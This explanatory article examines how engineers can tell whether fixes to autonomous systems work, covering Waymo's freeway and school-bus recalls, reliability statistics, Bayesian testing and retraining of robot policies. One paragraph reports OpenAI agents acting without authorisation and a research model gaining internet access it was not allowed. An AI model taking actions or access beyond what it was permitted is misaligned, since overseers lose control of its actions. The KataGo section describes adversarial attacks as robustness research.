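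It isn't clear why the count starts on 1 October. If the cars made no such mistakes in August and September, the June remedy may have worked until something else changed. Waymo had been expanding its service area in California, so its cars may have met more roadworks. A later software release could also have introduced a regression, as the August release had a year earlier. Waymo could tell these explanations apart by checking which software each of the eight cars was running, but the published accounts do not give the versions.

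The dates of the best-known incidents are also uncertain. The California DMV described three cars entering a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, which relies on the Associated Press, dates an entry into a construction zone to 5 November. Waymo's chronology lists three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. There may have been entries on both days. The date matters because Waymo narrowed the operating domain between the 5th and the 9th.

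In a separate incident on Interstate 280, unrelated to construction, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic so that someone could clear debris from the road. They do this by driving slowly across the lanes ahead of traffic, so the boundary is a few moving patrol cars. A Waymo car sped past the waiting traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder. According to Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back.

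The June remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A car on an ordinary stretch of freeway would not normally detect this, so the improvement, as Waymo described it, would not have applied to the officers on Interstate 280.

### California's order and the November recalls

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driving without a human driver on the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency acted because Waymo's cars had kept entering active construction zones despite the corrective actions and restrictions already in place. The order became public on 17 November and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo has also stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars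 still drive on ordinary streets.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed freeway lanes, numbered 26E086, has no software remedy yet, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filings, says all the cars had received an interim remedy by 11 November.

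The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car had correctly stopped at a junction when an officer signalled to it. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Once the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Its software had recognised the signal but did not retain it while the officer was out of sight.

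Waymo finished installing an update for this on 6 November, almost six months after the collision. There is no report of the failure happening again. But the company knows of only one such collision in all its driving before the update, so a few weeks without another are little evidence that the update worked. The fault resembles the one with the school buses, because in both cases the car stopped properly and then moved too soon. Engineers who test the response to any stop signal should keep the test running until the signal has ended, and put a lorry in front of the signal halfway through.

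### Same fault, different fault or missed case

When a failure comes back, the engineers' next step depends on why. If the patch left the original fault in place, it did not work, and the engineers may have misunderstood the cause. If a different fault produced the same result, the patch may be sound, and they need to look for other ways the failure could happen. If an interim restriction missed a case, the original fault was there all along and no repair has been tested. The public evidence is enough to sort Waymo's repeated failures roughly into these three groups.

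| Recurrence | Likeliest explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| School bus in Austin, 12 January | Different fault, same result | Why the software needed to ask |
| Other school bus incidents after the hotfix | Unknown | NHTSA has not published the causes |
| Floodwater in Atlanta, 20 May | Restriction missed a case | Whether the road was one that the recall covered |
| Freeway entries, 18 May | Different fault, same result | Both groups of cars may have failed to recognise a closure |
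| Freeway entries, 1 October to 6 November | Same fault, partly repaired | A later software release may have added a new one |
| Patrol cars on Interstate 280 | Case outside the June remedy | How the software classified the patrol cars |
| Freeway entries, 9 November | Restriction missed a case | Which roads Waymo had excluded on 6 November |

The least certain entry is also the most important, because the eight cars between 1 October and 6 November were the first real test of the June software. Tiền Phong reports that they failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or works vehicles. In June, Waymo gave failure to recognise a construction zone as one of two causes, and it promised only that the remedy would improve recognition. If the software went from recognising, say, 95 closures in 100 to recognising 99, it would be much better, but cars would still drive into closed lanes.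 On this reading, the June remedy made the failure less likely without removing the fault.

Waymo attributed the autumn entries to unusual circumstances, which suggests new cases that the June software was not built to handle. Both explanations could be true of different cars. The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also includes the sixth generation. If some of the autumn entries involved sixth-generation cars, they would not be direct evidence that the June remedy failed, because it was designed for the older system.

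The restrictions are easier to judge. On 6 November Waymo tried to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, which requires knowing in advance where the closures are. Roadworks move, start early and are sometimes unscheduled, so a car that drives on freeways at all will meet closures it wasn't warned about. After 11 November Waymo took its cars off freeways altogether. This restriction needs no list of closures and should hold as long as the map marks freeways correctly. It also disrupts service the most, because some trips become much longer and others are no longer practical.

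In both the flood and freeway cases, the narrower restriction failed within weeks or days because it relied on a forecast of where the danger would be.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo has answered its critics with three main points. It has reportedly had no school bus citations since March 2026. Nobody was hurt and nothing was hit when its cars passed school buses before the hotfix or entered closed lanes in the autumn. Its cars also crash less than human drivers do, with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes by the company's own figures, which Rivers cites.

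The first point is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete record because somebody has to see the incident and issue one. The first event that Waymo linked to the August release led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. If the cars have now been through a full autumn term without a citation, that would be more persuasive than the absence of citations in July.

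The absence of collisions is also evidence, since a car that enters a closed lane can still avoid the people and machines in it. Waymo pointed out in the school bus recall that the systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working throughout. But road workers rely on the cones to keep traffic out, and they may step backwards without looking. A couple of dozen entries without injury are too few to establish how often one would injure someone. The claim also leaves out the May collision at the junction with the police officer, which falls under a different recall.

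The comparison with human drivers is the strongest of the three. At the Austin bus stop on 12 January, five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus. If Waymo withdrew its cars, many of its passengers would travel with human drivers, and some of those drivers would pass school buses too. A regulator that looked only at Waymo's mistakes could easily make the roads more dangerous.

However, a low overall crash rate does not show that a particular repair worked. Serious crashes mostly happen in ordinary traffic, where Waymo's cars drive nearly all their miles, so even a bad record around construction zones would hardly affect the average. Several cars can also make the same mistake on the same day, as when seven drove between the cones on 18 May and three entered closed lanes on 9 November. People misread cones too, but seven human drivers are less likely to do so in the same way on the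 same day, and roadside workers would have a better chance of noticing the first one and moving out of the way before the next.

Waymo could make a better case by publishing how many closed lanes and stopped school buses its cars encountered before and after each change. Eleven entries in six weeks would be a much lower failure rate if the cars had encountered 50,000 closures than if they had encountered 500.

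## How much failure-free running shows that a fix works?

Suppose Waymo did publish how many stopped school buses its cars had met since the hotfix, and none of the cars had driven past one. Ten buses would be almost no evidence that the fix works, while a million would be convincing. A short calculation shows how many are needed for the record to be useful.

### The bound for zero failures

An encounter is any occasion when the failure could happen, such as the robot passing an open door. If the robot fails at each encounter with probability p, it gets through one safely with probability 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, it gets through n encounters in a row safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

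To test the claim that p is below some target, an engineer supposes that p is exactly at the target and works out how often n clean encounters would then occur. If the answer is 5 per cent or less, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below the target. That point comes when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

The top of this fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is very close to −p, so the engineer needs about 3/p failure-free runs, where p is the target failure rate.

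Suppose a robot left through an open door once in every 1,000 encounters before it was patched. If the patch is useless, the robot still has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 1,000 encounters without a failure, and about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000. So 3,000 clean encounters are decent evidence that the patch helped, but they don't show that it eliminated the failure, because a patch that cut the rate to 1 in 5,000 would produce the same clean record 55 per cent of the time.

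To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the robot fails once, they need about 47,000 encounters in total, because it takes longer for the chance of seeing at most one failure to fall to 5 per cent than for the chance of seeing none. They should choose between these two trials before they start. If they plan for 30,000 encounters and extend to 47,000 only after a failure, a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gets two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. They should also find out why the robot failed, because if the original fault caused the failure, the patch did not remove it.

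The 95 per cent confidence level means that a robot that misses the target has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this patch works, which also depends on how likely the patch was to work before testing.

### Rates before and after

When failures continue after a patch, engineers have to compare rates. The number of encounters often changes at the same time as the software, as it did around Waymo's school bus hotfix. These invented figures show how misleading the raw counts can be:

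| Period | Failures | Encounters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 12 | 12,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After it, with a larger fleet | 20 | 60,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| After it, with a restricted fleet | 4 | 2,000 | 1 in 500 |

Failures rise from 12 to 20 in the larger fleet, even though the robots have become three times as reliable. The restricted fleet has only four failures despite a doubling of the failure rate.

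Either change in the rate could be luck. For the larger fleet, one sixth of the encounters came before the patch. If the patch changed nothing, each of the 32 failures had a one in six chance of falling in that period, so engineers would expect about five failures before the patch. They would see twelve or more only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the improvement is very likely real. For the restricted fleet, the same calculation gives a 19 per cent chance of four or more failures after a patch that changed nothing, so the doubling is weak evidence of harm.

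The earlier failure rate may also be an overestimate, because companies tend to write patches just after a failure or a run of them. If the robot's rate of 1 in 1,000 came from a single failure in 1,000 encounters, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 1 in 40,000. At that rate, the robot would have a 93 per cent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure even if the patch did nothing.

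### What the calculation assumes

The bound of three divided by the target holds only if the encounters are independent and representative, no failure goes undetected, and the software stays the same. Real trials rarely meet all these conditions.

Thirty robots might make 30,000 passes, each going through its own door 1,000 times. If the failure depends mainly on the door, such as whether it is glass, the engineers have effectively run only 30 tests. They can claim only that fewer than about one door in ten causes the failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for one kind of dependence between tests by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

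A trial is representative if it contains the same mixture of conditions as ordinary work. Thirty thousand passes in July are weak evidence of how the robot will perform in low winter sun. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody then had a way to calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

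Missed failures weaken the claim proportionally. If only half of the robot's exits are detected by staff or in logs, 30,000 encounters with no recorded exit support a claim that the exit rate is below 1 in 5,000, instead of 1 in 10,000.

### Earlier mileage after a new release

The last condition, unchanged software, is especially hard to meet for a company that keeps improving its robots. If its fleet has 10,000 encounters a month and gets a new release every month, no version will reach the 30,000 encounters that the claim requires.

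The engineers may want to count encounters from earlier versions. Suppose the fleet had 25,000 encounters and one failure before the patch. The engineers can discard that record and collect 30,000 failure-free encounters with the new version. Or they can assume that the patch changed nothing, keep both the encounters and the failure, and collect 22,000 more encounters for a total of 47,000. They can't keep the 25,000 encounters but leave out the failure on the grounds that it has been fixed. They would then need only 5,000 more encounters, and most of the evidence for the patch would predate it.

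Even keeping everything is cautious only if the patch did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini call the possible loss of reliability from a bad fix "unbounded". In their view, the only way to be confident that a fix introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused.

Engineers can sometimes argue that encounters from before a release should still count because the release did not change the relevant behaviour. This argument relies on good records and on impact analysis, which can miss things. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a European railway standard that recommends a million hours of operation for the most critical equipment, with even minor changes documented. By the zero-failure bound, a million failure-free hours would support a failure rate below about three per million hours.

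### Failures too rare to test for

Some safety targets are far stricter than that. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, engineers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

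Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether repeated repair could reach the target sooner. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to about 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They extended this trend and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last fault alone would take some 340,000 years of testing to appear.

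According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is because faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and each repair brings a smaller improvement. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. There is also evidence that some large systems stop improving after many repairs, when the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

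According to the two researchers, an observer with no prior opinion about the software should, after any period without failure, give it an even chance of running at least as long again before it fails. After a thousand hours without failure, there is an even chance of at least another thousand, which is very little help if the target is a billion.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research organisation RAND, compared the mileage needed to assess the safety of self-driving cars by deaths, by injuries and by crashes. It used 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, including 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

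| What the test should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

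The mileage in the bottom row also gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects to Kalra and Paddock's assumption of a small fleet. He calculates that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. His arithmetic is right, and Waymo's cars have already driven about 271 million miles. But a fleet of that size would already be in public use, and Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could demonstrate before release. The fleet's software would also change many times in 14 years.

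A patch doesn't always have to meet such extreme targets. A few million miles can provide useful evidence about ordinary crashes, and a delivery robot may pass thousands of doors in a week. But a fix for a rare failure takes much longer to test. Cruise estimated that collisions like its dragging accident happen at most once every 10 million miles. Even at that rate, the company would have needed to drive 30 million miles without one to show that a patch had made them less frequent.

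### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound is the same whether the engineers reproduced the fault and proved the repair or simply guessed. Bayesian inference takes this difference into account. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trial, and updates those probabilities using the results.

Few engineers could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a trial produces few or no failures, small differences between priors can greatly alter the conclusion. Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and colleagues have worked on a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers supply only what they can justify, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in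 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method searches all of them for the one that gives the least favourable result, as Zhao and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

For the invented robot, suppose the engineers want to claim a rate below p = 1 in 10,000. Before the trial, they have confidence θ that the patch has brought the rate down to ε = 1 in 100,000 or lower. The least favourable prior then contains only two possible rates:

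1. If the patch met the engineers' expectation, the rate is exactly ε. A lower rate would make a clean trial more likely, and so a clean trial would favour the patch more strongly.
2. If it did not, the rate is just above p. The claim is then false, but only barely, so the robot has the best possible chance of getting through the trial anyway.

After n clean encounters, the engineers' confidence in the claim is at least

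θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ at 50 per cent and 10,000 clean encounters, a patch that worked would produce the clean record about 90 per cent of the time, and one that narrowly missed the claim would do so about 37 per cent of the time. The engineers can raise their confidence from 50 to 71 per cent. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Confidence in the patch before the trial | After 10,000 clean encounters | After 30,000 | Clean encounters needed for 95 per cent |
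|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 21 per cent | 62 per cent | 57,000 |
| 50 per cent | 71 per cent | 94 per cent | 33,000 |
| 90 per cent | 96 per cent | 99 per cent | 8,300 |

Engineers who start out 10 per cent confident that a fix works need almost seven times as many failure-free encounters as those who start out 90 per cent confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar comparison for self-driving cars and notes that high initial confidence could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount.

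A company can therefore shorten its trial by choosing an optimistic starting figure, which is the method's main weakness in practice. That figure should come from evidence such as a reproduced fault, a good impact analysis or the company's record with earlier patches. Yin and colleagues found that at least one in seven of the operating system fixes they sampled was incorrect, so a robot maker that starts at 90 per cent should be able to show why its own fixes do better. The company should also write the figure down before the trial begins.

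### When the system has just changed

The same formula also applies to faults that a patch might have introduced. Suppose long experience has convinced everyone that the robot bumped into people less than once in 100,000 encounters under the old software, and the engineers are 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. As the bottom row of the table shows, they need 8,300 clean encounters with the new version to raise that confidence to 95 per cent. More experience with the old version can't raise the initial 90 per cent, because the remaining doubt is about the patch.

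This assumption lets engineers keep using their evidence about ordinary running, but it doesn't show that they have repaired the failure. If the old robot left through the door once in 1,000 encounters, a new version that is "no worse" may do so just as often, so the engineers need a reason to expect that it will leave less often.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. They report that 1,000 clean winter scenarios were equivalent to about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit of further winter driving levelled off. The exact figures need checking, because they report a minimum confidence of 84.4 per cent for 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, but the formula above gives 82.7 per cent for their inputs. They leave software updates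 to future work, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and others wrote in 2022 about reusing a car's safe record after an improvement.

Engineers can also make a smaller claim, covering only the next period of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a new type of aircraft needs only enough evidence on its first day for, say, six months with a small fleet, rather than proof of a failure-free lifetime. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion, 9,000 clean encounters give a 90 per cent chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that Bishop and colleagues have combined this stepwise approach with conservative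 Bayesian inference. The stepwise approach suits a staged release, but engineers may have to start again with a small fleet after a new patch.

### Difficult scenarios, near misses and simulation

Developers often reply that they can seek out dangerous encounters instead of waiting for thousands of ordinary ones. In favourable cases, this takes far fewer encounters. Suppose the robot fails only at glass doors in low sun, which make up 1 per cent of its encounters. If it passes 300 varied tests in those conditions, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such encounters, and so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 overall. Supporting the same claim through ordinary running would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

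This is valid only if the engineers know how common the difficult conditions are. If glass doors in low sun make up 5 per cent of encounters, the same 300 tests support only 1 in 2,000. The engineers also need evidence that the robot doesn't fail elsewhere, because the 300 tests cover none of the other encounters. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software engineers could usually identify the stressful conditions, since failures tend to come from odd combinations of events rather than a measurable load. They regarded stress testing mainly as a way to find faults. Their doubt applies less to a robot's physical behaviour than to its code, because braking, for example, gets steadily worse as a floor gets wetter.

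Near misses happen more often than failures, so engineers can use them to estimate how well a patch prevents failures, but only if the patch leaves the ratio between the two unchanged. Suppose the robot used to stop with one wheel over the threshold 50 times for every time it left the room. A patch that works at wooden doors but not at glass ones could eliminate most of those stops while the robot continued to leave through glass doors.

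If a safety monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that engineers must use data logged before the monitor acted to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and that the result depends on their model of how other people would have moved.

Such records also need to distinguish between types of failure. In Salako and Muhammad's invented log, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A cruder log would record only the total, four errors. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from crude records even when they try to use them cautiously.

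Simulation can supply almost any number of encounters, but they are useful evidence only if the simulated robot fails for the same reasons as the real one and about as often. Engineers can check part of this by running the old software in the simulator first. If the simulated robot doesn't leave through the door about once in 1,000 encounters, a clean record for the new software is only weak evidence that the fix works.

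Any remaining doubt about the simulator limits what simulated runs can show, however many there are. Suppose the engineers give the patch a 50 per cent chance of working, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator lacks whatever triggers the failure, in which case even a useless patch would never fail in simulation. An unlimited number of clean simulated encounters would then raise their confidence in the patch to only 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. To be more confident, they would have to test the simulator against the real robot or collect more real encounters.

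## Does retraining remove a learned failure?

A learned policy has only its weights, so engineers usually correct it by adding examples and training it again. This often makes a failure much rarer, but it does not guarantee that the failure is gone, and it can make the robot worse at things nobody meant to change. By contrast, when engineers correct a hand-written rule, they can explain why the new line of code should work.

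### Why there is no line to correct

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state into movements. *VLA-Retain* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models, ranging from 0.88 billion to 7.54 billion weights.

A far smaller network is enough to show why changing a weight is unlike changing a line of code. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use one that turns a single number x into an output. For x between 0 and 2, it calculates

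−max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

Suppose x is a sensor reading, the output is a steering command, and the output of −1 at x = 1.5 is too low. An engineer doubles the weight on x in the second term, changing it from max(0, x − 1) to max(0, 2x − 1), and the output at x = 1.5 rises to 0.5. But the second term is now positive whenever x is above 0.5, where before x had to be above 1. The output at x = 0.75 therefore changes too, from −0.75 to −0.25, although it was already correct.

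In a policy with billions of weights, each weight can affect the robot's movements in a vast number of situations, so no engineer could work out by hand all the side effects of changing one.

### The repair loop

Engineers therefore repair a learned policy in a loop:

1. They run the robot and collect the situations in which it fails.
2. A human operator takes control in those situations and demonstrates what the robot should have done.
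3. The engineers add these corrections to the training data and retrain the policy.
4. They test the new policy, collect its remaining failures and start again.

The loop goes back to DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger addresses a weakness of plain imitation. A person demonstrating how to drive down a corridor stays near the middle, so the recordings contain no examples of steering away from a wall. A policy trained on them may drift toward a wall, where it has no examples to follow, and then make a bigger mistake.

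With DAgger, the policy does some of the driving itself. The expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the engineers add these labels to all the earlier data. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out, they then choose the policy π that minimises

Σ ℓ(π(s), π\*(s)),

where the sum covers every situation s collected so far, π\*(s) is the expert's action, and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from it.

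Retraining can lower the total error while raising the error in one situation, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy will handle any particular situation correctly, including the one that prompted the repair.

Current systems mostly let a human decide when to step in. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a model for handling soft objects such as cloth, adds only data recorded while the operator has control, so the new examples concentrate on what the policy gets wrong. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also records the robot's last five seconds, so the operator can return the robot to a moment before the mistake grew and correct it from there. After each round, the researchers retrain from the same public model, not their previous version. This stops side effects from accumulating across rounds, but it also means the new policy is not a small edit of the old one.

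Poor corrections can be worse than none. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), a robot learned from videos of people. When the researchers paired a human's action with a failed situation without adapting it to the scene, the retrained policy succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for a policy trained without corrections. Corrections can also cover the wrong situations. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot that researchers steered into failures by remote control so they could record recoveries. They concluded that these staged failures may not have matched the ones the policy got into by itself, and the final success rates were lower than they had hoped.

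### Success before and after

Retraining on good corrections can greatly improve a robot's performance. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) used a software agent to repair failed runs in simulation. Retraining on these repairs raised the success rate on ten long manipulation tasks from 79.4 to 87.8 per cent, measured in runs separate from the repair data. With 50 runs of each task, failures fell from 103 to 61. Retraining only on the policy's own successful runs raised the rate to just 81.4 per cent, presumably because those runs contain little information about recovering from mistakes.

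*EndoRSI* (2026) reports a similar trend on a physical robot that inserts an endoscope. Four successive versions succeeded in 2, 8, 14 and 17 of 21 attempts, so the last version still failed about one time in five. From the third version on, the training data included situations from shortly before a failure, with the correct action changed to "stop advancing but keep steering". The researchers also altered the robot's instructions between versions, so retraining may not account for the whole gain.

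Neither result shows how retraining affected the robot's behaviour in other situations, which Xu and colleagues measured in simulation. They retrained each of their five models to cope with one kind of change, either a moved camera or a noisy image, and altered only the part of the model that processes images. They then ran the old and new versions through the same 10,030 test episodes, which were based on 40 tasks and covered seven kinds of change: camera view, image noise, lighting, background, the layout of objects, the robot's starting state and the wording of the instruction. The test episodes used different camera positions from the training data, so the camera results show how well each correction worked on new positions.

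| Model retrained for moved cameras | Success with unseen camera views, before | After | Average change in the six other conditions | Worst change in any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% | 94.5% | +1.4 points | −2.8 |
| π0.5 | 70.7% | 92.7% | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% | 83.4% | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% | 34.7% | −10.1 | −17.8 |
| X-VLA | 19.6% | 89.0% | −4.6 | −10.7 |

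Retraining cut X-VLA's failures with a moved camera from four out of five episodes to one out of nine. The model must have learned something general about camera positions, because the positions tested were not in its training data. But one in nine is still a high failure rate, and the model got worse at other things.

### Patching a known weakness in Go

A policy can handle every example in its training data correctly and still fail on others of the same kind. These failures are hard to measure on a robot because nobody has a list of all the ways it could fail at a door. The board game Go allows a stricter test, since researchers can train an attacker to search for weaknesses automatically.

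Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied KataGo, a program that normally plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although amateurs could beat the attacker. KataGo misjudged certain ring-shaped groups of stones, which novices can easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues examined three defences and trained new attackers against each.

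| Defence | Result against the known attack | New attackers' win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Training that included positions from the attack | The original attacker won no games | 92% with a slight variant, 91% with a different kind of attack |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn | The program lost only a few per cent of games to attackers it had trained against | 90% and 81% with further variants |
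| A different type of network, without special training | The original attacker won 2.5% of games | 78% with another variant |

The first two defences passed the usual test of a patch, which is to replay the original failure. But the researchers broke each one with only about 5 to 26 per cent of the computing used to build the defended program.

The third defence tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the weakness arose because its type of network judged groups of stones too locally. The new type of network had the same weakness, so the old type can't be the whole explanation. The researchers now suspect the training method, in which the program plays against itself. Other researchers have combined the two types of network, as in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Tseng and colleagues cite work on one such hybrid that resisted the attack better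 but was still vulnerable.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games won only 4 per cent when the program examined eight times as many positions before each move. But other variants still worked when the program searched much more deeply. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data. The researchers then trained another attacker, which beat the May version in 56 per cent of games.

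KataGo's attackers were searching for its weaknesses. A retrained robot doing ordinary work would not face such a search, so it would fail much less often than KataGo did. The win rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a failure will recur, but they are much better evidence about whether the fault is gone. Human players see the variants as the same trick and can counter them all equally easily. KataGo learned to handle the variants in its training data without learning what they had in common, even though Go has fixed rules and the weakness was well understood. There is little reason to expect better from a robot policy that has to deal with glass doors, low sun and people.

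OpenAI had to repair its safeguards repeatedly in 2026, though for software agents, not robots. After its agents acted without authorisation in July, the company paused some training and added safeguards. In September a research model got limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company tightened its restrictions and monitoring. Two outside evaluators had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They had not verified the company's fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training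 after security overhaul* (2026).

### Losing other skills

Training on new examples changes weights that older skills also depend on, which can damage those skills. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a general model that could answer questions about pictures was trained only on robot movements. Its score on one test of visual understanding fell from 88.87 per cent to 0.04 per cent. The test uses yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the decline.

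Correcting an existing robot policy usually does less damage than a complete change of job like that one. When Xu and colleagues ran their retrained models on the original, unaltered tasks, success fell by no more than 3.8 percentage points in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, NORA-1.5's success rate fell from 94.7 to 81.3 per cent after retraining for moved cameras.

The models' performance dropped more under unusual conditions. In nine of the ten cases, they became worse at following reworded instructions, although the researchers had changed only the part that processes images. This is probably because the rest of the model had learned to work with the original image processing, so changing it gave every later step slightly unfamiliar input.

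Some researchers are more optimistic. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) both found little forgetting when models learned one task after another. *Simple Recipe Works* used reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of several conditions, including the large pretrained model.

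These results fit reasonably well with those of Xu and colleagues. Studies of forgetting test whether a model can still do its earlier tasks, and most of Xu and colleagues' models could. The larger losses appeared when someone also moved the objects or rephrased the instruction. A company that retests only the standard tasks could easily miss these losses.

Engineers can try to protect the older skills, but Xu and colleagues found no method that worked for every model. Training on a broader mixture of conditions gave all five models a better overall result than training for one condition, but each still got worse in at least one respect. Averaging the old and new weights reduced the losses in the two models they tried, but it also reduced the improvement with moved cameras. A third method penalised changes in the output of the image processing. With this method, X-VLA's average result in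 the other conditions went from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 1.2, while OpenVLA-OFT's went from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 23.1.

### New failures behind a better average

A retrained policy can also fail in cases that the old version handled, even while its average improves. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied updates to image classifiers, calls these cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is

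(cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all cases).

Suppose an old policy fails in 100 of 1,000 test cases and the retrained one fails in 60. The retrained policy may have fixed 40 cases and broken none, or it may have fixed 90 and broken 50, for a negative flip rate of 5 per cent. Its success rate is 94 per cent either way, but if it broke 50 cases, the robot now fails in situations that its owner had reason to think were safe.

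*F4R* (2026) shows how an average can hide this. After one round of retraining, a robot's success rate at putting fruit in a basket rose from 65 to 100 per cent, while its success rate at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60 to 50 per cent. The average rose from 62.5 to 75 per cent. The rates for each task are all multiples of 5 per cent, so each may come from only 20 attempts, in which case the fall could be due to chance. A second round of retraining, which used the new failures, raised the success rate on the cup task to 90 per cent.

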